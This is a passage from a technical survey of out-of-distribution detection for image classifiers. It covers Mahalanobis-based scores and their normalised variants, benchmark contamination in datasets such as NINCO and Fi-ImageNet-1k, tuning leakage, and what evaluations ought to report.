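Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians fitted to the SwinV2-B's features and compared their lengths with those of the real features. The sampled lengths were nearly constant within each class, while the real ones varied far more, both within and between classes. The real lengths also had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were much more common than under a Gaussian. On the ViT, the real lengths were roughly as expected under the Gaussian model.

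The assumption of a shared covariance also failed on the SwinV2-B. The relative difference between a class's variance and the shared variance along a random direction, squared and averaged over directions and classes, was 0.26 for the SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the ViT. The square roots of these averages show that a class's variance typically differed from the shared variance by about 51% on the SwinV2-B and 22% on the ViT.

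On the SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis score depended largely on the length of the feature vector. Images with long feature vectors looked out-of-distribution and images with short ones looked in-distribution, whichever dataset they came from. When Müller and Hein doubled the features of every NINCO image, the detector rejected all of the images. When they halved the features or set them to zero, it accepted all of them.

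That last result looks absurd, but it follows from how the score works. Over the training images, the squared distance to an image's own class mean averages exactly the number of features, here 1,024, because the same deviations determine the covariance matrix:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(h_i-\hat\mu_{y_i})^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(h_i-\hat\mu_{y_i}) = \mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\Sigma) = d.$$

A distance threshold that accepts 95% of ID images must therefore be large. A vector of zeros has a squared distance of $\hat\mu_c^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu_c$ to class $c$, and it is accepted if this distance is below the threshold for at least one class. Large variation in feature length increases the covariance along the class means, which makes this distance smaller. The zero vector is then closer to a class mean than real images are, and the score does not reject inputs for being too close.

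On 17 sets of simple synthetic images that should be easy to reject, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of at least 10% on five sets with a ConvNeXtV2, ten with a SwinV2 and 14 with a transformer based on CLIP. Plain black or single-colour images produce weak activations and thus short feature vectors, which explains these failures.

The explanation is less clear for natural photographs. Müller and Hein attribute the SwinV2-B's poor result to the many OOD images with short features, yet they found that NINCO images often have longer features than ImageNet images do. Short features clearly can let an OOD image escape detection, but they may not account for all of the 58.2%.

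### Dividing by the length

The proposed fix, Mahalanobis++, borrows a step from the nearest-neighbour detector. It divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance, and does the same to each test image's feature vector. On the SwinV2-B, it lowered the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as the ViT's original figure. The number of failed synthetic sets fell to zero on all three networks just mentioned.

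Normalising the features also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. The wrongly rejected in-distribution images came from 634 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the original detector and from 728 with normalised features. The typical mismatch between a class's variance and the shared variance fell from about 51% to 35%.

Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks on five OOD datasets. The table gives average FPR95. The ViT compared with the SwinV2-B above was trained with "Augreg", a recipe that uses a tuned mix of image augmentation and regularisation.

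| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative | Relative, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 networks | 42.5% | 34.9% | 41.8% | 38.9% |
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% | 36.9% | 30.6% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% | 90.2% | 63.7% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% | 30.8% | 31.5% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg with other fine-tuning | 54.2% | 38.2% | 47.0% | 39.1% |
| ViT-L/16, augreg | 21.0% | 23.9% | 25.2% | 25.8% |
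| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% | 62.5% | 70.4% |

Normalisation improved the Mahalanobis score on 41 of the 44 networks, and on 30 of them Mahalanobis++ was the best detector tested. ViM averaged 41.9%. On CIFAR-100, normalisation lowered the average FPR95 across eight networks from 52.5% to 44.1%.

Two of the three exceptions are augreg transformers. Their feature lengths were already nearly constant, so normalisation corrected nothing and removed a little useful information. The third is the standard ResNet-50, where normalisation helped on near-OOD images (from 75.5% to 65.4%) but hurt on far-OOD images (from 32.2% to 43.0%).

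The two ViT-B/16 networks in the table started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the learning rate and augmentations used in the final fine-tuning. The second was slightly more accurate, at 85.1% compared with 84.5%, but its Mahalanobis score accepted twice as many OOD images. Müller and Hein don't know why the augreg recipe produces features that work so well with the Mahalanobis score.

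They argue that normalisation works because it makes the features more Gaussian. Measurements on these networks fit that explanation, but in Li and colleagues' ResNet-50 experiment, detection was better with a worse covariance fit, so a good fit doesn't guarantee good detection. *MahaVar* (2026) keeps the normalised features and also uses how the distances vary across classes, because the distances have a sharp minimum and the smallest distance alone doesn't capture that sharpness.

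### The shape of the feature space

Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the ID features that predict whether the Mahalanobis score works on a given network. They too treated the squared distance as a sum over directions, with each squared deviation divided by the within-class variance in that direction. For each direction, they measured how much more OOD images contribute to the sum than ID images do, on average. They then recomputed the FPR95 using only the $K$ directions with the most variance, or only the $K$ with the least.

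No pattern held for all networks. Some detected OOD images almost as well with a few high-variance directions as with all of them, while others needed most of the directions. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k got its best result mainly from low-variance directions. A large average gap between the scores of ID and OOD images didn't guarantee good detection, because the scores of ID images can vary so widely that they overlap with those of OOD images. A BEiT v2 fine-tuned on ImageNet had larger gaps in many directions than one fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, but detected OOD images no better.

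#### Local dimension and spectral slope

They found a better predictor by combining two measurements. The first, local intrinsic dimension, estimates how many directions the training features fill around a given point. With $r_j$ for the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, it is

$$m(h) = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}.$$

If the features near $h$ lie along a line, about half of the $k$ neighbours are within half the distance $r_k$, and $m$ is about 1. If they lie on a flat sheet, about a quarter are that close, and $m$ is about 2. Janiak and colleagues used $k = 50$ and averaged over the dataset.

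The second measurement, the spectral slope $s$, describes how fast the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the log variances, $\log \lambda_i \approx a + s\,i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance in direction $i$. If $s = -0.01$, each direction has about 1% less variance than the one before, so the variance falls by a factor of about 2,100 over 768 directions. The Mahalanobis score then weights a deviation in the last direction about 2,100 times as heavily as an equal deviation in the first.

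Across networks, a lower product $m|s|$ correlated with better detection for the plain score, the relative score and the score with a single global Gaussian. Computing the product requires no OOD images, so it could help someone compare networks before deployment.

#### Choosing how much length to remove

Mahalanobis++ removes length completely. Janiak and colleagues made the amount adjustable:

$$\phi_\beta(h) = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert^{\beta}}.$$

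The direction stays the same and the length becomes $\lVert h \rVert^{1-\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ gives Mahalanobis++. For two vectors of length 16 and 64, $\beta = 0.5$ produces lengths of 4 and 8, which reduces their ratio from 4 to 2. A negative $\beta$ exaggerates differences in length, and a $\beta$ above 1 reverses which vector is longer.

To choose $\beta$, they compute $m|s|$ on held-out ID images for values of $\beta$ from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25. Among the values between the two ends, they pick the one whose product differs most from the average of the products at the ends. On most networks the product peaks between the ends, so this rule usually picks a $\beta$ with a high product, even though a low product is the good sign when comparing different networks.

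Janiak and colleagues reply that a relation found across networks need not hold within a single network as $\beta$ changes. That is true, but it means the rule's results support it more than the theory does. They also propose a three-term formula, fitted to each network, for how strongly ID scores vary with $\beta$. The formula's median rank correlation with the measured variation was 0.54, but the correlation differed widely between networks.

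The results, again in FPR95, favour the rule only slightly. The first four rows are averages over 21 networks.

| Score and test | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta$ chosen by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, five datasets | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| Relative, five datasets | 38.3% | 37.5% | 37.3% |
| Mahalanobis, NINCO | 46.5% | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Relative, NINCO | 42.8% | 42.1% | 41.8% |
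| ViT-B/16 with augreg, five datasets | 35.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| CLIP-based ViT-B/16, five datasets | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| Large EVA02, five datasets | 37.0% | 37.8% | 40.2% |

The rule helps mainly by avoiding the harm that full normalisation does on networks like the augreg ViT. On the large EVA02, the rule gave worse results than either fixed choice.

These averages also weaken the case for Mahalanobis++. It beat ViM by 7 percentage points on Müller and Hein's 44 networks, but the two were nearly equal on these 21, at 37.6% and 37.7%, so the choice of networks can decide which detector looks best.

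The relative score helped most on networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, in line with what Ren and colleagues saw on CIFAR. For an EVA02 model fine-tuned only on ImageNet-21k, it lowered the FPR95 from 56.5% to 36.7%. DINOv2, which is trained on images without labels, was an exception, and its FPR95 rose from 33.8% to 41.4%.

### The training recipe

The networks in these studies differ in architecture, size and pretraining data all at once. To isolate the effect of training, Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, using 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets.

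Detection tended to improve with accuracy only among networks less accurate than the original ResNet-50, which classifies 76.2% of images correctly. In this group, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Most of these less accurate networks had been trained to resist adversarial attacks, which lowers accuracy. Among networks more accurate than the original ResNet-50, the correlation was −0.08, so AUROC tended to fall slightly as accuracy rose.

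Training recipes such as MixUp, which blends two images, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, raise accuracy. But Krumpl and colleagues found that such strong regularisation also compresses the features and narrows the range of the top logits, which makes ID and OOD images harder to tell apart.

They also split the variation in AUROC into its sources. The kind of OOD data (near, far, very far or synthetic) accounted for 34%. Another 21% came from the combination of network and detector, far more than from either one alone. When they left out the near-OOD sets, on which all detectors struggle, the combination's share rose to 33%.

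SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, but its results varied a lot. SCALE, ASH and ReAct each had their best or nearly their best results on the original ResNet-50, which researchers usually use to develop detectors. These three depend on particular activation patterns that newer training recipes change. GRAM, which uses feature statistics from many layers, and fDBD, which uses distances to the classifier's decision boundaries, were steadier. On average, their AUROC was 1.7 and 2.2 points lower, respectively, than on the original network.

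For networks trained with modern recipes, Krumpl and colleagues recommend either using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, including nearest neighbours, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis score, or testing detectors on the network in question. Their main study covers one architecture. Even for that architecture, their advice on the relative score calls for caution, because the score did very badly on far-OOD images with Müller and Hein's ResNets.

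### The layer

All of this work uses the features just before the final layer, although the 2018 method combined several layers. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, found that these features can be a poor choice for medical images. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell two conditions apart on chest X-rays, then added a grey square or a white ring to test images and computed the Mahalanobis score after every step of the network. Squares were easiest to detect in the earlier layers, and rings at a different depth. Tuning the layer weights for one shape made the other harder to detect.

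They repeated the test with real differences between scans. One set of networks learned to recognise fluid around the lungs from scans without medical devices, and its OOD images were scans with pacemakers. Another set learned only from men's scans, and its OOD images were women's scans. Both are covariate shifts, since the diagnosis remains valid. The table gives AUROCs for the ResNet-18.

| Method | Pacemakers | Women's scans |
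|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| Mahalanobis, final features | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers with equal weight | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| The same without the final features | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 75.1% | 72.2% |

With the usual layer, the score is barely better than guessing. The last row is an upper limit because finding the best layer required the OOD images, and the best layer differed between the two tests. Training a network to find fluid does little to preserve traces of a pacemaker in its final features, so earlier layers can hold information that later ones have lost.

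Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore proposed using four detectors at different depths and flagging an image if any of them does. With thresholds tuned on both kinds of OOD scan, this reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of ID and OOD images handled correctly) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a single weighted sum of layers. In practice, nobody could tune the thresholds on anomalies that haven't appeared yet, and each added detector brings its own false alarms. If each of the four independently rejected 5% of ordinary scans, together they would reject 18.5%.

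## Since 2019: how far the benchmarks can be trusted

Almost every AUROC and FPR95 so far comes from a test that counts every image from the classifier's own dataset as ID and every image from a second dataset as OOD. This takes little work because nobody has to look at the images, but it assumes that no image in the second dataset shows a known class and that the datasets don't differ in some other way that raises or lowers the scores.

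The second assumption often fails. CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so researchers have to shrink photographs from other datasets to match. Some resizing methods leave jagged edges and noise that CIFAR images lack, and a detector that responds to these can separate the datasets regardless of what the photographs show. Zhang and colleagues left the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet out of OpenOOD v1.5 because obvious artefacts made detection trivial. ODIN and Generalized ODIN achieved some of their best-known results on these two datasets, and part of those gains may come from the artefacts.

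Image collections also differ in style. The iNaturalist test set for ImageNet contains only plants, and Textures contains surfaces with patterns such as stripes. A high AUROC on either could mean that a detector recognises new classes, or only that it recognises a different kind of photograph.

### Rankings that change with the dataset

In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) compared both kinds of novelty. They trained one ResNet-18 on 500 of ImageNet's classes and another on 217 of the 434 classes in Places, a collection of scenes. They tested each network on random noise, images from the other dataset, and the unused classes of its own dataset, whose photographs match the training images in style. They tuned all detectors on noise alone to avoid favouring any photographic test set. The table shows AUROC.

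| Score | ImageNet: noise | ImageNet: other dataset | ImageNet: unused classes | Places: noise | Places: other dataset | Places: unused classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 97.6% | 82.3% | 78.5% | 75.8% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| ODIN | 100.0% | 90.6% | 85.2% | 88.9% | 49.9% | 47.4% |
| OpenMax | 85.5% | 79.2% | 74.1% | 99.2% | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Mahalanobis, final features | 88.6% | 59.2% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 69.3% | 71.4% |

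ODIN has the best result in every ImageNet column, but it is slightly worse than guessing on the unused Places classes. The Mahalanobis score does best there. Roady and colleagues found that scores based on the classifier's outputs did well when the classifier was accurate. Their classifier was 78% accurate on ImageNet and 55% on Places.

They also trained networks with background images from the other dataset, a method related to Outlier Exposure. For the Places network, this raised MSP's AUROC from 60.4% to 86.0% for detecting images from the other dataset, but only from 58.9% to 60.0% for detecting the unused Places classes. The network apparently learned to recognise the dataset that supplied its background images, and very little about new scenes.

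*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on 16 pairs of small-image datasets, using the same training procedure and no OOD images for tuning. The Mahalanobis score beat MSP on 14 pairs and ODIN on 12, but this lead depended on the amount of training data. With a tenth of the data, it beat MSP on seven pairs and ODIN on only three. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the drop to the covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate. A simpler distance without a covariance matrix beat the Mahalanobis score on ten pairs with the reduced data, but lost to it on 12 with the full data.

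Two artificial datasets show that no detector would be best on every dataset, however carefully it was implemented. In the first, the OOD points lie far from all the training data and far from the boundary between the classes. MSP assigns them higher confidence than the ID points and has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, next to a few stray ID points. MSP has an AUROC of 100% on this dataset, and the distance has 32.5%.

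### Known objects in the OOD images

The first assumption, that OOD images show no known class, often fails for ImageNet. Its 1,000 classes cover so many everyday things that photographs from other collections often contain one of them. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets and counted those with an object from an ImageNet class. They ignored unclear cases, at most 6.7% of any sample.

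Some out-of-distribution test sets contained whole classes that should have been excluded because they overlap with ImageNet classes. Places, for example, has a "hayfield" class, and ImageNet has a class for hay. Other images had labels that matched no ImageNet class but still showed an object from one, such as the pictures of zebras in the "striped" class of Textures.

OOD test images that also contain an in-distribution object penalise better classifiers. One photograph shows a flying fox, which is OOD, in front of oranges, an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the test counted the image as a missed OOD detection. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which was counted as a correct rejection.

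In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for a current classifier, a large EVA02, by comparing its results on the whole OOD sets and on the samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues had cleaned. Each FPR95 is the lowest among 21 detectors on that set.

| OOD set | Images with ID objects | FPR95, whole set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
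| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

The cleaned samples are small, with between 151 and 383 images in these rows, but the direction is the same in all of them. Species, a collection of plants, animals and fungi, shows how misleading the whole sets can be, because 57% of its images contain a known object. A detector that accepted 95% of the images with a known object and rejected all others would have an FPR95 of 0.95 × 57%, or 54%, on Species. That is worse than the real detector's 40.2%. The real detector gets a better score because it also rejects many of the images that contain known objects.

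Cleaning also changes the comparison between detectors, because the contaminated sets understated the Mahalanobis score's advantage over MSP. With a vision transformer, cleaning Species lowered FPR95 by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points.

### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that only a manual check of each image could produce a clean and difficult test set, because automatic filtering would require a detector that already solves the problem. They picked 64 classes outside ImageNet, most of them species of animals, plants and fungi, and inspected every image. Their software showed a classifier's top five predictions beside each image to help them remember ImageNet's 1,000 class names. They removed an image if any part of an object from an ImageNet class was visible or if they were unsure. The resulting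 dataset, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images.

They read the class definitions strictly. For example, ImageNet's orangutan class lists the scientific name of the Bornean species, but also the plain word "orangutan", so they did not count a Sumatran orangutan as OOD.

On NINCO, the Mahalanobis score worked best for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k but often did worse on other networks. The relative Mahalanobis score was more dependable, ranking best or nearly best on most networks. Few other detectors consistently beat MSP. The maximum logit improved on MSP mainly for the easy classes and did no better on the hard ones.

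Detection performance on NINCO varies enormously between classes, so an average over the dataset can mislead. The best combination of network and detector accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it usually mistook for sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it mistook for bagels. People also find the fur seals hard to identify, but a classifier trained on all of ImageNet-21k identified 92% of them correctly, so the photographs contain enough information to recognize them.

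This work is also the source of the 17 synthetic sets on which Müller and Hein later tested Mahalanobis++. They include plain black, white and grey images, which a broken or covered camera could produce. A detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images. ViM, the Mahalanobis score and the relative Mahalanobis score, which were among the best detectors on difficult photographs, each failed several sets on at least 21 of 26 networks. On one ConvNeXt, ViM and the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP rejected them all.

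### New classes in the same style

A test set with clean labels can still differ in style from the training images. To minimize covariate shift while testing new classes, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) took the images for *ImageNet-OOD* from ImageNet-21k, whose creators had collected them in the same way as those of the standard 1,000 classes.

ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It excludes every class above or below an ImageNet class in WordNet, the dictionary of concepts from which ImageNet takes its class names. "Frozen dessert" is excluded, for instance, because it includes ice cream, which is an ImageNet class. The dataset also excludes all living things, since WordNet sorts these inconsistently, and pairs that look alike in a photograph, such as viola and violin. Choosing the classes by hand took 20 hours, and checking the images took six more.

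It can also be unclear what counts as a new class. A network trained only to distinguish dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned "animal" and "vehicle". A cat is then a new class by name, but it could equally be an unusual example of the "animal" class the network has learned. Yang and colleagues excluded such cases by working out the most general categories that would still separate ImageNet's classes.

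The ImageNet-OOD paper compared semantic shift (images of new classes, from its own dataset) with covariate shift (drawings and other renditions of known classes). It matched groups of each kind by their distance from the nearest ImageNet images, as measured by a separate network. At equal distance, newer detectors such as the energy score, ViM and ReAct responded more strongly to the renditions than to the new classes. Zooming in on one photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's label unchanged but lowered the image's rank among the ImageNet-OOD scores by about 38% with ViM and 40% with ReAct. The detectors even responded strongly to covariate shift on networks with random weights, which have learned no classes.

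In tests of nine detectors across 13 network architectures, the newer detectors performed only slightly better than MSP on ImageNet-OOD, although they clearly outperformed it on NINCO. Yang and colleagues suspect that sets like NINCO, which combine images from several sources, contain hidden covariate shifts that help the newer detectors. That is plausible, but the results may also differ because the two studies used different networks and because ImageNet-OOD contains no animals or plants, which make up much of NINCO.

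### What OpenOOD standardised

Published results were hard to compare because every paper picked its own test sets, so Zhang and colleagues standardized them in OpenOOD v1.5. For ImageNet, the benchmark uses SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD sets, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD sets. It also sets aside OOD images for tuning and requires that the classes used for training with outliers, tuning and testing never overlap. The first version of OpenOOD had let outlier classes used in training reappear in the test set, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification for any detector that trained with outliers.

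OpenOOD v1.5 compared about 40 methods and found no overall winner. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ReAct raised MSP's far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 93.7%, but on CIFAR-10 it scored slightly below MSP on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. The nearest-neighbour detector had the best near-OOD result of all post-hoc detectors on CIFAR-10 but did worse than MSP on ImageNet's near-OOD sets.

A second version of the test, full-spectrum detection, adds corrupted, redrawn and newly collected images of known classes to the in-distribution side. A detector should accept these images, but Zhang and colleagues found that this was a serious challenge for every current approach. Their result agrees with the finding that many detectors respond to style.

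Some test sets remained contaminated after they were standardised. SSB-hard is still one of OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, although 41.6% of the sample that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked contained known objects. The Vendi Novelty Score accepts three quarters of SSB-hard as in-distribution, and some of those acceptances are correct. Contamination doesn't explain all of the difficulty, though, since the EVA02 network still had an FPR95 of 24.0% on the cleaned sample.

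### Unknown objects inside ImageNet

ImageNet's validation set, which most tests use as ID data, contains some OOD images. A 2026 project called ReImageNet relabelled all 50,000 images in the set and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues turned some of these into a new OOD set.

Two annotators judged every image independently, using a description from a language model, the results of a reverse image search and examples of the ImageNet classes most likely to cause confusion. When they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the group dropped any image it could not agree on. They found a known object in 962 images, classed 980 as ambiguous and confirmed 655 as OOD. One of the OOD images shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

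These 655 images form Fi-ImageNet-1k. They came through ImageNet's own collection process, so a detector cannot identify them by a difference in collection style. The table shows the best FPR95 among the 21 detectors.

| Network | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 24.2% | 33.5% | 69.0% |
| Large EVA02 | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% |
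| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | 18.1% | 38.4% | 64.4% |

Newer networks have improved greatly on the older sets but much less on this one. Sampling error does not explain the gap, because even with 655 images the 95% margin is below 3.9 percentage points. The best detector beat MSP by 4.7 to 15.8 points on all eight classifiers tested. This is some evidence that the newer scores detect more than style, although picking the best of 21 after seeing the results overstates their advantage.

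Fi-ImageNet-1k is an extreme test because its images were chosen from those that people had mistaken for ImageNet classes. Such images would be far rarer in an ordinary stream of unfamiliar photographs. ImageNet's training images probably have similar labelling errors, so the classifiers may have learned some of the same confusions. For example, a network trained on barbs labelled "electric ray" would be expected to give other barbs that label with confidence.

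Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested image-text models. With class names alone, the best FPR95 was 71.8%. They then added a list of "negative" labels for things outside ImageNet and measured how much of an image's similarity falls on the known names:

$$S_{\text{neg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} e^{s_c(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{s_c(x)/\tau} + \sum_{m} e^{\hat s_m(x)/\tau}}.$$

Here $s_c$ is the similarity to known class $c$, $\hat s_m$ the similarity to negative label $m$, and $\tau = 0.01$. Suppose only two labels matter, and a picture of a barb has a similarity of 0.25 to "electric ray" and 0.28 to the negative label "Denison barb". The score is then $1/(1+e^3)$, or about 5%, compared with 100% without the negative label.

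With 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, listed by a language model, as negative labels, the best FPR95 fell to 51.3%. With the true names of the objects in the 655 images as negative labels, it fell to 6.0%. The image-text model can evidently tell these objects apart when given their names, but in practice nobody knows the right names in advance. The best list of negative labels also depends on the test. On Places, the average FPR95 was 47.7% with negative labels from WordNet and 73.4% with the close relatives. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the close relatives did better, at 58.6% compared with 74.6% for the WordNet labels.

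### A trained class among the OOD data

A test can also give misleading results if the data used to fit the detector contains the class treated as OOD. Balachandran's *Decodable but Not Detectable* (July 2026) reported an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, on a collection of scanned documents. The test used memos as the OOD class, but memos were in both the network's training data and the detector's fitting data. The detector correctly rated them as familiar, and the test counted this as failure. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC for the same class was 0.911.

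Balachandran turned this into a test for such leaks. A class seen in training is easy to separate from the others with labelled examples, but a detector fitted to data that include the class should not flag it as OOD. The test therefore signals a possible leak if a simple classifier given the OOD labels has an AUROC of at least 0.95 while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores both have AUROCs below 0.65.

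In an experiment with four image classifiers, the test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings. Both missed leaks involved CIFAR-10's cat class. The most convincing evidence comes from pairs that differ only in the fitting data. The better detector's AUROC was 0.25 to 0.78 when that data included the OOD class and 0.81 to 1.00 when the class was removed.

Balachandran then audited 24 standard pairs of image datasets. The test flagged only one, CIFAR-100 as the training data with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, using a ResNet-50. This pair is naturally hard and had no leak, because CIFAR-100's narrower classes cover much of what CIFAR-10 shows. It passed with a vision transformer.

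This is reassuring about only one kind of mistake. The audit did not include ImageNet, and it can't detect objects from the training classes in the OOD images. CIFAR-10 with STL-10 as the OOD data passed the audit, although the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. By Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition, most of STL-10 is not OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Choosing settings without the answers

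Tuning on images from the same OOD dataset used for testing inflated the early results of ODIN and the 2018 Mahalanobis method. A common safeguard is to tune on one half of an OOD dataset and test on the other. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, October 2026) showed that this offers little protection, because a detector can learn to recognise the dataset, which helps it just as much on the second half.

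The table compares AUROC under two procedures for 11 ImageNet classifiers and six CIFAR-100 architectures. Both procedures used the same test images. In one, the detector could learn from the other half of the same OOD dataset. In the other, it learned only from different OOD datasets.

| What the fit adjusts | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
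|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| A weight for every feature | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

A detector with a weight for every feature appears nearly perfect on ImageNet under the usual procedure, but most of the gain disappears on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector ends up six points worse than the one with no parameters to fit. The difference is larger at a fixed threshold, where the ImageNet detector's FPR95 rises from 5.0% to 35.3%.

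Lee and Kang traced the effect to information about individual classes. If a test set contains many seals, a fitted detector can learn that images near the sea lion class are usually OOD, which doesn't help it detect textures. To test this, they gave one detector the distances to all class means in a fixed order and another the same distances sorted by size, so that it couldn't tell which class each distance belonged to. On ImageNet, the gap between the two procedures was 8.3 points with the fixed order and 3.1 with the sorted distances.

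A formula describes the gap for linear detectors. Let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the average ID features to the average features of OOD dataset $t$, measured relative to the spread of the features, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle between $\Delta_t$ and the corresponding vector for the other OOD datasets. The separation lost on a new dataset is

$$\lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t).$$

If $\lVert \Delta_t \rVert = 2$, a detector fitted to dataset $t$ has an AUROC of about 92% on that dataset. A detector fitted to the other datasets has an AUROC on $t$ of about 90% if $\cos\theta_t = 0.9$, but only 71% if $\cos\theta_t = 0.4$. These cosines are close to the averages that Lee and Kang measured for inputs that hide the class and inputs that reveal it, respectively.

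A single constant is usually tuned on the dataset that OpenOOD designates for tuning. Choosing it on other datasets instead changed the result by no more than 0.02 points. The designated dataset comes from a source that is also one of the test sets, but adjusting only one number leaves little room to exploit this.

Tuning a detector without any OOD images is harder. Random noise is always available, but settings that work on noise may not work on photographs. Roady and colleagues tuned ODIN on noise and tested it on Places, where it detected noise with an AUROC of 88.9% but new classes with 47.4%. Another proposal is to retrain the classifier without some of its classes and treat those as OOD. When Lee and Kang tried this on CIFAR-100, the chosen constant varied tenfold depending on which classes they left out, and the detector did worse than one with no constant.

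The detector with nothing to fit is their own. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distances $d_c$ from an image's length-normalised features to the class means, and a higher score means more OOD:

$$S(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c(x).$$

The score had a higher average AUROC than Mahalanobis++ on 16 of the 17 networks. A score like this avoids the question of tuning, although researchers still had to choose its formula.

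### What an evaluation has to report

A trustworthy evaluation reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, since progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the other. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, for example, ASH's large lead over MSP on far-OOD images mostly disappears on near-OOD images. Lee and Kang also found that weighting the two groups equally in the average, rather than weighting each dataset equally, changed CIFAR-100 results by more than a point.

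An evaluation also needs several networks trained in different ways. In the same study, the energy score's AUROC ranged from 52.5% to 90.4% across the 11 ImageNet classifiers, so a paper that tested only one network could present the score as excellent or worthless, depending on which network it used. Tajwar and colleagues' results suggest that evaluations should also vary the size of the training set.

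Somebody has to check each OOD image for objects from the training classes, and the paper should state what was done with the unclear images. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting results for each OOD class, which lets a reader see that a detector with a good average accepts nearly every fur seal as in-distribution.

Finally, a paper has to state which images were used to choose the detector's settings. If a detector learned more than a single constant from OOD data, it should be judged by its result on a dataset from a source it never used. Lee and Kang's comparison takes one additional run.

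## Since 2022: whether detectors find new classes or errors

Most tests count a detector as successful when it separates images of one dataset from images of another. People who install a detector usually want it to stop the classifier's mistakes, which is a different aim. It helps to keep three questions apart:

- Does the image come from a different source than the training data?
- Are the features or outputs it produces unusual for this network?
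- Is the classifier's label wrong?

A trained classifier directly provides features and outputs, but not where an image came from or whether the predicted label is wrong. An image's origin is the same whichever network processes it, but whether the predicted label is wrong depends on the network, since two classifiers trained on the same data make different mistakes.

The table shows the possible combinations for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

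| Image | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| ID | An ordinary dog labelled "dog" | An ordinary frog labelled "ship" |
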